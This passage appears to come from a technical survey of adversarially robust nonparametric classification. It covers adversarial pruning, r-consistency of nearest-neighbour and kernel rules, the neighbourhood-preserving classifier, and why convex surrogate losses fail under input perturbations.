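This condition averages over the remaining training inputs, whereas the earlier one averaged over new test inputs. Pruning followed by nearest neighbours or a kernel classifier is r-consistent for every distribution and every r > 0, by two corollaries. The requirements on k_n, the bandwidth and the kernel are the same as for separated distributions. In particular, k = 1 is enough even when labels are noisy, although the 1-nearest-neighbour classifier is neither consistent nor robust on such data without pruning.

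The proofs of the corollaries cover most of the data with small balls, as in the separated case. They also show that pruning keeps at least half of the sample, since all examples with the more common label already form a separated subset. Nearly all remaining examples therefore lie in balls that still contain a fixed fraction of the pruned sample, and the earlier arguments apply to these balls.

### Why the theorem holds

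The proof of the main theorem compares the greatest possible astuteness A*_r, the share of examples that remain after pruning, and the trained classifier's astuteness on new data.

**The pruned sample is large enough.** The training examples at which an r-optimal classifier is astute form an r-separated subset, again by the midpoint argument. If no r-optimal classifier exists, one very close to optimal can be used instead. In a large sample, this subset's share of the examples is close to A*_r. Pruning keeps the largest r-separated subset, so the share it keeps is at least A*_r, up to a small error. It does this without using η or the optimal regions.

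**The classifier is astute at most of the remaining examples.** The argument is the same as for separated distributions, with a remaining example x_i in place of the test input. The condition ensures that Z_{r−γ,r}(x_i) is below 1/3 for nearly all remaining examples, and the classifier is astute at radius r − γ at each such example.

**Astuteness on the training sample carries over to new data.** This inference needs care because the classifier was fitted to the same examples. Ordinary accuracy does not carry over. With 10% label noise, for example, 1-nearest-neighbour correctly classifies all of its training examples but only 82% of new ones.

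A positive radius makes such memorising impossible. Finitely many balls of radius γ, chosen before seeing the sample, can cover most of the probability. If the classifier is astute at radius r − γ at one training example in a ball, it predicts that example's label throughout the ball and up to r − 3γ beyond every point in it. So when γ is small, the classifier cannot be astute at two training examples in the same ball that have different labels.

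Each ball that contains an astute training example thus has a single label, and there are only finitely many ways to label the balls. In a large sample, the share of examples that match a labelling is close to the probability that a new example matches it, for all labellings at once. This includes the labelling the classifier produces, even though that labelling depends on the sample. The classifier's astuteness at radius r − 3γ on new data is therefore at least its astuteness at r − γ on the training sample, minus a small error.

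Combining the three steps gives an astuteness of at least A*_r minus a small error, at a radius just below r. The last step holds for any learning algorithm, with or without pruning.

### Limits of the guarantee

The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and its proof suggests that the required sample can be very large. The last step of the proof needs enough examples to estimate the probabilities of all combinations of balls, and a standard bound makes this sample size proportional to the number of balls. Covering the ten-dimensional cube from the earlier example takes 10¹⁰ balls of radius 0.05.

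Pruning does not fix histograms, because it leaves a separated sample unchanged. On the earlier distribution with an empty cell between the classes, a histogram's astuteness at r = 0.1 is 0.8 with or without pruning. For the same reason, the boundary from the kernel 1/(1 + u²) is still too close to the rarer class in the two-point example.

The proof also relies on midpoints, although Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri state the theorem for all totally bounded metric spaces. In Pydi and Jog's space, where any two distinct points are 1 apart, an adversary with r = 0.6 cannot move any point. Pruning would still delete every example with the rarer label, so the classifier could be far from optimal. The theorem holds in normed spaces and their convex subsets, where midpoints exist.

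The theorem covers two labels and exact pruning. The greedy method also leaves a separated set of examples, but that set's share of the sample may be well below A*_r.

### Keeping confidently labelled examples

Wang and colleagues had earlier proposed a repair that aims for the robustness of the Bayes classifier instead of the greatest astuteness. They first showed that an unmodified k-nearest-neighbour classifier approaches the Bayes classifier's robust regions if k grows at least as fast as √(dn log n), under suitable continuity conditions. A k this large makes the majority vote reliable around all points simultaneously, including those an adversary would choose. But for 10,000 examples in ten dimensions, the expression is about 960 before multiplying by a constant. They considered such values too high for practical use, so they designed a modified 1-nearest-neighbour classifier.

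Their algorithm has a separation distance r, a confidence margin Δ and a failure probability δ:

1. For each training input, look at its k_n = 3 log(2n/δ)/Δ² nearest training examples. If the share of +1 labels is above 1/2 + Δ, the input's confident label is +1. If the share is below 1/2 − Δ, it is −1. Otherwise the input has no confident label.
2. Mark an example if its own label equals its confident label and all training inputs within r have the same confident label.
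3. Find the largest subset that contains all marked examples and in which differently labelled examples are more than r apart. Train the 1-nearest-neighbour classifier on it.

The final classifier uses one neighbour, but the confidence test uses many, about 157 with the experimental values n = 2,000, Δ = 0.45 and δ = 0.1.

The marked examples tend to lie where the Bayes classifier is robust, and their labels match its predictions. Wang and colleagues' theorem states that the robustness radius is close to r at inputs well inside such regions with enough data nearby. The proof supports a radius of only about r/2, because the algorithm separates examples with different labels by r instead of 2r, so the decision boundary can be as close as r/2 to a marked example.

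The two targets differ in the narrow-interval example. At r = 0.02, adversarial pruning separates examples with different labels by 0.04, which it does by deleting all the −1 examples. With the same separation and a Δ below 0.3, Wang and colleagues' algorithm marks the −1 examples between about 0.49 and 0.51 and must keep them. In a large sample, the resulting classifier predicts −1 between about 0.47 and 0.53.

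| Method, with labels 0.04 apart | Accuracy | Astuteness at r = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial pruning | 0.830 | 0.830 |
| Keeping confidently labelled examples | 0.866 | 0.826 |

Here the earlier method loses very little astuteness and gains much higher accuracy. It offers no such protection when the Bayes classifier is robust nowhere, as in the example where η oscillates quickly. In that case, the algorithm marks nothing in a large sample and keeps the largest separated subset.

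### An unstable subset with a stable score

Wang and colleagues considered keeping the largest separated subset without marking any examples, but rejected this because the subset "has poor stability properties even for large n". The worked example with r reduced to 0.05 shows that their concern is justified. The −1 example at 0.70 and the +1 example at 0.75 conflict only with each other, so deleting either gives a largest subset. Deleting the example at 0.75 leaves a single boundary at 0.40, whereas deleting the one at 0.70 gives two more boundaries, at 0.675 and 0.825.

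More data does not always remove the ambiguity. In the earlier example, inputs are uniform and η jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 at 0.5. With r = 0.1, pruning a large sample leaves a gap of width 0.2, with −1 examples to its left and +1 examples to its right. The expected number of remaining examples is the same for any gap centred between 0.4 and 0.6, because moving the gap to the right adds −1 examples on the left and removes +1 examples on the right at the same average rate.

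Chance differences between these counts decide where the gap goes, however large the sample is. In about 40% of large samples, the centre is within 0.02 of 0.4 or 0.6. Two samples of a million examples can therefore produce classifiers that disagree on nearly a fifth of all inputs.

The consistency theorem still holds because r-consistency concerns only a classifier's astuteness. All thresholds between 0.4 and 0.6 have the maximum astuteness, 0.72. More generally, all largest separated subsets of a sample have the same size, and the last step of the proof applies to whichever classifier the algorithm produces. Ties between subsets can therefore change the classifier, but in the limit they cannot reduce its astuteness below the optimum.

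The instability can still affect ordinary accuracy, which r-consistency does not control. In this example, accuracy is 0.90 if the boundary is at 0.5 but only 0.82 if it is at 0.4 or 0.6.

### Experiments with pruned data

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri tested pruning on the half-moons data with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.08, which makes the two classes overlap. They pruned at r = 0.1 and measured astuteness at the slightly smaller radius of 0.09, in line with the definition of r-consistency. As the training set grew, astuteness approached 0.8 for the 1-nearest-neighbour classifier and 0.7 for the histogram.

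The histogram had reached only 0.5 on the noiseless data. The improvement likely came from noise spreading the inputs around the two curves, which left fewer empty cells near them. The histogram is not optimal, since nearest neighbours did better on the same data. The experiment does not establish that 0.8 is the optimum, because it did not separately estimate the greatest possible astuteness.

Yang and colleagues had earlier tested the method on nine two-class datasets, including medical records and images reduced to 25 features. They trained nearest-neighbour classifiers, decision trees and random forests on data pruned at r = 0.3, with all features scaled between 0 and 1. For each classifier, they measured the average distance from a correctly classified test input to the nearest adversarial example that their attack could find. Pruning increased this distance for every classifier on every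 dataset. Adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data, reduced it for the 1-nearest-neighbour classifier on eight of the nine datasets.

The gains came at very different costs in accuracy, as these results for the 1-nearest-neighbour classifier show:

| Dataset | Examples kept | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Increase in distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 67% | 0.695 | 0.660 | 4.7 times |
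| Fourclass | 68% | 1.000 | 0.750 | 3.1 times |
| Half-moons | 57% | 0.920 | 0.840 | 2.8 times |
| Handwritten digits, 1 or 7 | 86% | 0.975 | 0.965 | 1.4 times |

The distances are measured only on inputs that each classifier gets right, so they do not reflect the lost accuracy. At r = 0.5, pruning removed too much data from several datasets. In the task of telling T-shirts from shirts, it kept only half of the images, and accuracy fell to 49.5%, no better than guessing.

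Wang and colleagues' algorithm matched adversarial pruning on four datasets and gave smaller distances on the other five. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* uses both methods as baselines. On breast cancer data, both had higher average errors under attack than the paper's new classifier and two kinds of adversarially trained neural network.

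## Robustness without a fixed radius

The r-optimal classifier uses the same radius, chosen before training, for every input. In *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri argue that no single radius suits all the data, because classes may be close together in some regions and far apart in others. They propose aiming instead for a classifier that is as accurate as the Bayes classifier and more robust where the classes are farther apart.

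### The problem with one radius

The overlaid circles from the kernel experiment show the difficulty. With probability 0.7, an input lies on a circle of radius 1 around the origin, where the more likely label is +1. Otherwise it lies on a circle of radius 0.2 around (0.5, 0), where the more likely label is −1. A fifth of the labels differ from the more likely one, so the Bayes classifier has accuracy 0.8.

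The two circles are 0.3 apart on the right, between (0.7, 0) and (1, 0). On the left, the point (−1, 0) is 1.3 from the small circle. A radius just below 0.15 does not reduce accuracy, but it protects (−1, 0) against shifts of only 0.15. A boundary halfway to the small circle would protect it against shifts of up to 0.65. If r is 0.65 for all inputs, robust regions with different labels must be more than 1.3 apart. The r-optimal classifier then predicts +1 everywhere, with accuracy 0.62.

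Chowdhury and Urner raised the same objection independently in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, and developed it in *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2022). In their example, four points in the plane are equally likely: (−1, 0.9) and (1, 0.9) have one label, and (−1, 1.1) and (1, 2) have the other. Because the two points on the left are 0.2 apart, no classifier can be astute on all four at a radius above 0.1. A horizontal boundary at height 1 is optimal at that radius, but it passes within 0.1 of (1, 0.9), and a better boundary could stay 0.55 away from that point. The fixed-radius score does not distinguish the two boundaries.

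### The neighbourhood-preserving classifier

The support of a distribution is the set of points around which every ball, however small, has positive probability. Let C₊ be the inputs in the support with η(x) > 1/2, C₋ those with η(x) < 1/2, and C₀ those with η(x) = 1/2. The neighbourhood-preserving classifier predicts +1 at any point x, inside or outside the support, if

dist(x, C₊ ∪ C₀) ≤ dist(x, C₋),

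and −1 otherwise. It therefore gives every point the Bayes label of the nearest input in the support. The printed definition omits the restriction to the support, but the proofs rely on it. Without it, η would also need values at points where no inputs occur.

For the two circles, the boundary is the set of points equally far from both. It is an ellipse that surrounds the small circle and crosses the horizontal axis at −0.35 and 0.85. The classifier's robustness radius is 0.65 at (−1, 0) and 0.15 at (1, 0).

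Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri measure robustness on a region V_x that is different for each input. For x in C₊,

V_x = { x' : dist(x, x') < dist(x', C₋ ∪ C₀) },

which contains the points that are closer to x than to any input without the same Bayes label. The definition for x in C₋ is the same with the classes exchanged, and for x in C₀ the region is just x itself. If the nearest input with a different label is at distance D from x, then V_x contains every point within D/2 of x. It may extend much farther in directions where there are no such inputs.

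The proofs assume that η is continuous, so every input in C₊ or C₋ is a positive distance from the inputs with other labels. This excludes the earlier distribution in which an input has label +1 exactly when it is rational. Under that distribution, every point is arbitrarily close to both classes, and all the regions V_x are empty.

### Accuracy without loss

The neighbourhood-preserving classifier's astuteness on the regions V_x equals the accuracy of the Bayes classifier. For an input x in C₊ and any x' in V_x, the distance from x' to C₊ is at most the distance from x' to x, which is less than the distance from x' to C₋. The classifier therefore predicts +1 throughout V_x, so it is astute at x when the label is +1, which has probability η(x). By the same argument, it is astute at an input in C₋ with probability 1 − η(x). At an input in C₀, the region has only one point and both labels are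 equally likely, so the classifier is astute with probability 1/2. Averaging these probabilities over all inputs gives the accuracy of the Bayes classifier.

The fixed-radius trade-off disappears because the regions V_x adapt to the distribution. Where the classes touch, V_x becomes very small near the boundary, so the classifier only has to resist changes that small there.

### In what sense it is the most robust

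Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri describe the neighbourhood-preserving classifier as the most robust one with Bayes accuracy, but another classifier with that accuracy can be more robust at some inputs. In the earlier example with no inputs between 0.35 and 0.65, the neighbourhood-preserving boundary is at 0.5. Moving it to 0.55 increases the robustness radius at 0.35 from 0.15 to 0.20 and reduces the radius at 0.65 from 0.15 to 0.10.

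No accurate classifier can be more robust than the neighbourhood-preserving classifier at every input. A classifier that agrees with the Bayes classifier must change its prediction somewhere on the line between a +1 input and a −1 input, so its robustness radii at the two inputs add up to at most the distance between them. For the closest such pair, the neighbourhood-preserving classifier divides this distance equally, so another accurate classifier can have a larger radius at one of the two inputs only if it has a smaller radius at the other.

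Their theorem expresses this limit in terms of regions. According to the theorem, if a classifier's astuteness on some collection of regions U_x equals the Bayes accuracy, then V_x cannot be a strict subset of U_x for every x. This claim does not hold for arbitrary regions. In the narrow-interval example, V_x for x = 0.5 is (0.475, 0.525), but the neighbourhood-preserving classifier predicts −1 on all of (0.45, 0.55). If each U_x is the whole interval around x on which the prediction stays the same, the classifier is robust on every U_x, and every U_x strictly contains V_x.

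A classifier f that has Bayes accuracy and is robust on every V_x can differ from the neighbourhood-preserving classifier only at ties, which are points equally close to both classes or at least as close to C₀ as to either class. To prove this, take a point x' that is closer to C₊ than to C₋ or C₀. Then x' lies in V_x for some x in C₊, and also in the regions of all inputs sufficiently close to x. These inputs have positive probability, so f must predict the Bayes label +1 at some of them, and by robustness also at x'. The same argument applies to −1.

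### Neighbourhood consistency

Like r-consistency, the corresponding definition for the regions V_x includes some slack. Instead of subtracting a small γ from a radius, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri use a factor κ between 0 and 1, which shrinks each region in proportion to its size. For x in C₊,

V_x^κ = { x' : dist(x, x') < κ · dist(x', C₋ ∪ C₀) },

and similarly for C₋. A rule is neighbourhood consistent if, for every distribution and all ε, δ and κ between 0 and 1, there is a sample size N such that, for n ≥ N, its classifier's astuteness on the regions V_x^κ is at least the Bayes accuracy minus ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.

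The region V_x^κ extends a distance of κD/(1 + κ) from x towards an opposite input at distance D. This is a third of D for κ = 0.5 and approaches half of D as κ approaches 1. For the two circles with κ = 0.5, the classifier's prediction must not change under shifts towards the small circle of up to 0.10 from (1, 0) and up to 0.43 from (−1, 0).

If a distribution is r-separated, V_x^κ contains the ball around x of radius 2rκ/(1 + κ), which approaches r as κ approaches 1. A neighbourhood-consistent rule is therefore also r-consistent on r-separated data. Histograms and kernel classifiers whose kernels decay too slowly are not r-consistent on such data, so they cannot be neighbourhood consistent.

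### Why k must grow faster than log n

A fixed k gives no robustness where labels are noisy. Letting k grow slowly with the sample size n makes nearest neighbours consistent but still does not guarantee robustness. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove this for inputs spread uniformly over [0, 1] with η(x) = x, where the Bayes classifier changes its prediction at 1/2. For this distribution, the k_n-nearest-neighbour classifier is not neighbourhood consistent if k_n is at most a constant times log n.

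With 10,000 training examples and k = 9 (close to the natural logarithm of 10,000), about 500 examples lie between 0.30 and 0.35, where the correct prediction is −1 but roughly a third of the labels are +1. These form 55 separate groups of nine consecutive examples, and each group has a +1 majority with probability about 13%. At a point in the middle of a group with a +1 majority, the nine nearest neighbours are the group's members, so the classifier wrongly predicts +1. The probability that no group has a +1 majority is about 0.0004.

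These mistakes occupy short stretches and have little effect on accuracy. But for κ = 0.5, the region V_x^κ of every input x between 0.30 and 0.35 contains this whole interval. A single wrong prediction there therefore makes the classifier non-robust at all of these inputs, which are 5% of the total.

More data makes such a prediction even more likely. With a million examples and k = 13, the probability of a wrong majority in one group falls to about 9%, but there are more than 3,800 groups, so the expected number of wrong majorities rises from about 7 to about 350. If k is a larger multiple of log n, the argument uses an interval closer to 1/2, where wrong majorities are more common. The probability of a wrong majority then falls only as a small power of 1/n, more slowly than the number of groups grows.

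*Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) shows that if η differs from 1/2 by more than Δ around a point, the vote of k nearby labels is wrong with probability of at most order exp(−2kΔ²). If k grows faster than log n, this probability falls faster than any power of n for any fixed Δ. The number of different sets of neighbours that a point can have grows only like a power of n, so all the votes can be right at the same time. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that nearest neighbours are neighbourhood consistent whenever k_n/n and (log n)/k_n both tend to 0.

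Wang and colleagues left open whether their much larger k, of order √(dn log n), was necessary. For a million examples in ten dimensions, this expression is about 11,750, while log n is about 14. The lower requirement is enough for neighbourhood consistency, so much of the difference probably comes from the method of proof. Bounding the error in the label counts of all balls through the whole sample allows an error of order √(dn log n), even for a ball with few examples. If the inputs are fixed first, only the labels inside the ball are random, and the error is of order √(k log n) for fixed d. But the theorem for smaller k holds only in the limit and does not show how much data a particular k needs.

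### Conditions for general weight functions

To cover kernels as well, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri count the groups of training examples that can matter in a vote. The splitting number T of a weight function on a sample is the number of different sets of the form

{ i : dist(x, x_i) ≤ α and w_i(x) ≥ β }

that arise as the point x, the distance α and the weight β vary. For a kernel that decreases with distance, each of these sets consists of the training examples inside some ball around x. In d dimensions with Euclidean distance, balls can pick out at most about n^(d+2) different subsets of n points, out of 2ⁿ possible ones. The bound for nearest neighbours is about n^(d+3), because ties in distance need a separate rule.

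Let the probability radius r_p(x) be the radius of the smallest ball around x with probability at least p. A weight function is neighbourhood consistent on a distribution if some sequence of positive integers t_n satisfies these conditions:

1. The weight function is consistent on the distribution in the ordinary sense.
2. For every p between 0 and 1, the expected value of the largest total weight, over all points x, on training examples farther than r_p(x) from x tends to 0.
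3. The expected value of t_n times the largest weight of any single example at any point tends to 0.
4. The expected value of (log T)/t_n tends to 0.

The condition on distant examples resembles the earlier one for r-separated data, but it measures distance by probability. At a point in a wide gap, even the nearest examples are far away, but the probability radius is also large, so those examples can have all the weight. In a dense region the radius is small, so the vote must be local.

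The sequence t_n connects the remaining two requirements. Since each weight is much smaller than 1/t_n, any t_n examples together have a negligible share of the vote. The outcome therefore depends on larger groups, whose labels average out more reliably. Suppose η is above 1/2 + Δ at all inputs in such a group. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent variables, the probability that the group's average label is below Δ is at most exp(−t_nΔ²/2). There are at most T groups, so the probability that at least one has an average label below Δ is at most T·exp(−t_nΔ²/2), which tends to zero because t_n grows faster than log T.

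The proof applies this to a point x' in V_x^κ for an input x in C₊. Since κ is below 1, x' is closer to x than to the other class by a definite margin. So for most inputs x, we can choose p and Δ such that a ball of probability p around each such x' contains only inputs with η above 1/2 + Δ. If we rank the examples in this ball by weight, the vote at x' is a weighted sum of the label totals of the top one, the top two, and so on. Each total over more than t_n examples is positive, and the rest of the vote is negligible, so the classifier predicts +1 at x'.

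For nearest neighbours, the largest weight is 1/k_n and log T is of order d·log n. The choice t_n = √(d·k_n·log n) satisfies both requirements exactly when k_n grows faster than log n.

### Kernels and histograms

A kernel classifier is neighbourhood consistent under these conditions:

- K decreases with distance and has a finite integral over d-dimensional space.
- h_n tends to 0 and n·h_n^d tends to infinity.
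- K(cu)/K(u) tends to 0 as u grows, for every c > 1.
- (n/log n)·K(u/h_n) tends to infinity for every u ≥ 0.

The last condition is new. In a gap at distance u from the data, the nearest training examples have weight K(u/h_n). If the bandwidth shrinks too fast, one example outweighs all the others there, and the classifier behaves like 1-nearest-neighbour, which is sensitive to noisy labels. The condition requires h_n·√(log n) to tend to infinity for the Gaussian kernel, and h_n·log n for the exponential kernel. Both bandwidths must therefore shrink extremely slowly. For example, 1/√(log n) falls by only 29% between a thousand and a million examples.

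Histograms fail again because of empty cells. In the earlier example on [0, 1], the empty cell with the default label −1 starts at 1/4, where the +1 inputs end. If the adversary has to stay inside [0, 1], the region V_x^κ of a +1 input at distance s from 1/4 reaches the empty cell when s is less than κ/4. The histogram therefore fails on a fraction κ of the +1 inputs. If the classes are equally common, its astuteness tends to 1 − κ/2, compared with a Bayes accuracy of 1.

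In the experiment on the two circles, the exponential kernel succeeded with bandwidth 1/(10√(log n)), and the polynomial kernel 1/(1 + u²) failed with bandwidth 1/(10n^(1/3)). Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri checked predictions on a grid with spacing 0.01 across each region V_x^κ, for κ = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and bounded how much the vote could change between grid points. The exponential kernel's astuteness approached 0.8 more slowly for larger κ.

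Each value is computed from only 60 test points, so the standard error for values near 0.8 is about 0.05. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of slow decay, because this kernel violates the integral condition as well. The integral of 1/(1 + u²) over the plane is infinite.

### The margin-canonical Bayes classifier and data augmentation

Chowdhury and Urner define nearly the same target, which they call the margin-canonical Bayes classifier. It also extends the Bayes labels to points outside the support by giving each one the label of the nearer class. They assume that inputs with η(x) = 1/2 have probability zero, and allow any label at points equally close to both classes.

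The adaptive robust loss measures robustness over balls. A classifier f incurs a loss of 1 at an example (x, y) if f(x) is wrong, or if f changes its prediction somewhere inside the largest ball around x on which the margin-canonical classifier is constant. In the narrow-interval example, this ball has radius 0.05 at x = 0.5, twice as far as V_x reaches. If the nearest boundary is on only one side of x, V_x may extend much farther than the ball on the other side.

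Nobody can compute this loss from data alone, because it depends on the unknown Bayes classifier. Chowdhury and Urner therefore replace the unknown radius with cρ_i, where ρ_i is the distance from training example i to the nearest training example with a different label. If c is at most 1/2, the balls around two examples i and j with different labels cannot overlap, because ρ_i and ρ_j are both at most the distance between the examples. They then draw random points from each ball, give them the label of the example at its centre, and train a classifier on them.

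They prove that 1-nearest-neighbour classification remains consistent with this augmentation for c ≤ 1/2, provided the labels have no noise, and conjecture that the same holds for other consistent rules. The theorem concerns ordinary accuracy and does not guarantee robustness. With noisy labels, the balls shrink as data accumulate. If inputs are uniform on [0, 1] and 1% of 10,000 labels are wrong, a correctly labelled example is on average about 0.005 from the nearest mislabelled one, so with c = 1/2 its ball has a radius of about 0.0025. Adversarial pruning deletes the mislabelled examples, but augmentation keeps them and adds more points with the same wrong labels.

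Chowdhury and Urner tested adaptive augmentation on small neural networks with c = 2/3, which is larger than their theorem allows. On five synthetic shapes in the plane, it gave the lowest adaptive robust loss in four cases. For data along sine curves, it reduced this loss from 0.29 to 0.14 and the ordinary error from 10.4% to 3.8%. In these tests, they estimated the robust loss from ten random points in each ball, which can miss small regions that an attacker would find. On all six real datasets, adaptive augmentation had the lowest ordinary error or tied for the lowest. Its adaptive robust loss was the lowest on only two, and on the heart disease and Parkinson's data it was higher than without augmentation.

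For a trained 1-nearest-neighbour classifier, one can also calculate a safe radius for each input. Let a be the distance from the input to the nearest training example with the predicted label, and b the distance to the nearest one with any other label. By the triangle inequality, the prediction cannot change until the input has moved by at least (b − a)/2. *Evolutionary Adaptive Metric Learning* (2026) proves a version of this bound for distance functions learned from data, and adds a training term that increases b − a. This radius describes only the trained classifier, so a prediction may be robust but wrong if the nearest training example is mislabelled.

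### Comparing the three targets

The neighbourhood-preserving classifier improves on an arbitrary Bayes classifier only where the support has gaps. If inputs occur everywhere, the two are identical. In the earlier example where η oscillates quickly on [0, 1], the neighbourhood-preserving classifier therefore has astuteness 0 at radius r, although a constant classifier reaches 1/2. Its astuteness on the regions V_x still equals the Bayes accuracy of 0.82, but away from the ends of [0, 1] each region is only r/8 long. If an attacker is known to be able to move inputs by r, the r-optimal classifier is the better target. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri leave open whether some other target could balance accuracy and robustness better for all distributions.

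Frank points out that choosing carefully among r-optimal classifiers can reduce the trade-off, since those for the same distribution can differ in accuracy. In the narrow-interval example, no such choice exists at r = 0.01, because the robust regions of the r-optimal classifier determine its prediction almost everywhere. The inputs in this example fill [0, 1], so the Bayes and neighbourhood-preserving classifiers have the same scores.

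| Target | Accuracy | Astuteness at r = 0.01 | What it sacrifices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes classifier | 0.890 | 0.856 | 0.002 of astuteness here; in distributions with gaps, possibly much more, because its boundary may lie anywhere in a gap |
| r-optimal classifier | 0.878 | 0.858 | The more likely label on (0.45, 0.46] and [0.54, 0.55); at r = 0.02, on the whole interval |
| Neighbourhood-preserving classifier | 0.890 | 0.856 | 0.002 of astuteness here; any guarantee at a radius chosen in advance |

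## Why convex training losses can mislead under attack

Nearest neighbours, kernels and histograms predict by a vote among stored examples. Many other methods, including linear classifiers, boosting and neural networks, search for a function that gives each input a real-valued score, and predict +1 where the score is positive and −1 where it is negative. Ideally they would minimise the number of errors, or of robust errors, but in practice they minimise a more convenient training loss. Under attack, a function can come arbitrarily close to the minimum of that loss and still have a robust error of 1.

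### Surrogate losses

The margin of f at an example (x, y) is y·f(x), which is positive when the score has the right sign. The 0–1 loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, so its average is the error rate. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) note in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* that minimising this average over a sample is computationally intractable for many classes of functions. Gradient methods do not help, because a small change to f usually does not change the number of errors.

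Learners therefore minimise the average of a surrogate loss φ(y·f(x)), a continuous function that falls as the margin α = y·f(x) rises. Common choices are:

- the hinge loss max(0, 1 − α), for support vector machines
- the logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−α)), for logistic regression
- the exponential loss e^(−α), for the boosting algorithm AdaBoost

All three losses are convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points on a loss's graph never falls below the graph. If the scores depend linearly on the parameters of f, the average loss is also convex in those parameters, so efficient algorithms can find its minimum.

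The adversarial version of a surrogate loss is its worst value within the adversary's reach:

φ_r(x, y, f) = max of φ(y·f(x')) over all x' within distance r of x.

Suppose f(x) = x and r = 0.5, and take an example at 0.3 with label +1. Its hinge loss is 0.7, but the adversary can move it to −0.2, where the prediction is wrong and the hinge loss is 1.2. This worst-case loss is φ_r, and adversarial training of neural networks minimises its average. With the 0–1 loss in place of φ, this average is the robust error L_r(f).

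### Calibration and consistency of a loss

A surrogate loss is consistent for a distribution if every sequence of functions whose average surrogate loss approaches its minimum also has error approaching the lowest possible. It is simply called consistent if this holds for every distribution. Unlike the consistency of a learning rule, this property involves averages over the true distribution instead of samples, which isolates the harm done by replacing the 0–1 loss.

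Calibration is the same guarantee at a single input. If x has label +1 with probability η and f gives it the score α, the expected surrogate loss there is

C(η, α) = η·φ(α) + (1 − η)·φ(−α).

The loss is calibrated if, for every η, scores that bring C close to its minimum also bring the probability of error at x close to its minimum.

*Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) restates a theorem of Bartlett and colleagues that a convex loss φ is consistent exactly when its slope at 0 exists and is negative. The slope of C at α = 0 is (2η − 1)·φ'(0). If φ'(0) is negative and η exceeds 1/2, C is still falling at 0, so its lowest values are at positive scores, which give the Bayes label. The loss max(0, −α) has a kink at 0, so its slope there does not exist, and a function that scores 0 everywhere minimises it whatever the data are.

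Without an adversary, calibration and consistency are equivalent. The loss at x depends only on f(x), so if f can be any function, the learner can choose its score at each input separately. Minimising the average loss then means minimising C at each input. Conversely, if calibration fails, consistency also fails for some distribution concentrated on one input.

This guarantee depends only on the sign of the score, so small scores are harmless without an adversary. With the exponential loss, the best score is ½ ln(η/(1 − η)), which is 0.42 for η = 0.7, 0.02 for η = 0.51, and 0 for η = 1/2. At η = 1/2 both signs are equally good, and Bartlett and colleagues' definition of calibration excludes this case.

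As with astuteness, an adversary prevents the learner from treating inputs separately. The learner can also now go wrong at η = 1/2. A function with one sign throughout the ball has a robust error of 1/2, but a function with both signs has a robust error of 1, because the adversary can cause an error whichever label is correct.

### A counterexample with one input

*Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (Meunier, Ettedgui et al., 2022) shows that every convex loss fails under attack. Suppose all examples are at a single input x, with η(x) = 1/2. Let the score f_n be −1/n at x and +1/n everywhere else.

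If the label is +1, the adversary leaves the example at x, where the margin is −1/n. If the label is −1, the adversary moves it to any other point in the ball, where the margin is also −1/n. The average adversarial surrogate loss is therefore φ(−1/n), which tends to φ(0) as n grows.

If φ is convex, no function can have an average surrogate loss below φ(0). A function that gives x the score α has an average loss of at least ½φ(α) + ½φ(−α), which by convexity is at least φ(0), since 0 is the midpoint of α and −α. The functions f_n therefore approach the minimum surrogate loss, even though each is wrong on every example under attack.

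| n | Hinge loss of f_n under attack | Logistic loss of f_n under attack | Robust error of f_n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.100 | 0.744 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.010 | 0.698 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1.001 | 0.694 | 1 |
| Lowest possible value | 1.000 | 0.693 | 1/2 |

Other sequences, such as the constant scores 1/n, avoid the problem. Their surrogate loss tends to the same minimum, and their robust error is 1/2. The example of f_n therefore shows that a nearly minimal convex loss does not guarantee a low robust error, but it does not show that training usually leads to such a function.

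The limit of f_n, a score of 0 everywhere, minimises both the surrogate loss and the robust error if a score of 0 always counts as the same label. Frank and Niles-Weed (2023) point out in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* that comparing exact minimisers is therefore not enough under attack, although it is enough without an adversary. Training algorithms produce a sequence of approximate minimisers, and each can be bad even if their limit is good.

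Frank and Niles-Weed show the same failure when both classes are uniformly distributed over the same ball and the adversary can move any point in the ball to any other. Frank calls a nearly identical distribution "fairly atypical", and convex losses are safe for many distributions with a density, namely those whose r-optimal classifier is unique up to degeneracy.

The failure can also occur without noisy labels. Suppose half of the examples are at −0.1 with label −1 and half are at 0.1 with label +1, and let r = 0.2. The adversary can move both kinds of example to 0, so the surrogate loss is again at least φ(0) for a convex φ. A function with score −1/n at 0 and +1/n elsewhere has a surrogate loss of φ(−1/n) and a robust error of 1, while a constant classifier has a robust error of 1/2. Here η is 0 at −0.1 and 1 at 0.1, and the adversary creates the tie by moving both kinds of example to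 the same point.

### Linear models

*Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (Bao, Scott and Sugiyama, 2020) gave the first results on calibration under attack. It studied linear functions f(x) = w·x with a weight vector w of length 1, inputs in the unit ball and Euclidean distance. The adversary can lower the margin by exactly r by moving an input straight towards the decision boundary. An example is therefore classified correctly under attack only if its margin exceeds r, and a score between −r and r is an error for either label.

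At η = 1/2, a calibrated loss must make φ(α) + φ(−α) larger for scores between −r and r than for the best scores outside that range. If φ is convex, this sum is convex and symmetric in α, so it is lowest at 0, in the middle of the range it should penalise. So no convex loss is calibrated for these linear functions. For the hinge loss, the sum is 2 for every score between −1 and 1, so vulnerable and safe scores in that range have the same loss at η = 1/2. The adversarial version of a convex loss also fails, because for linear functions it is φ(α − r), which is still convex.

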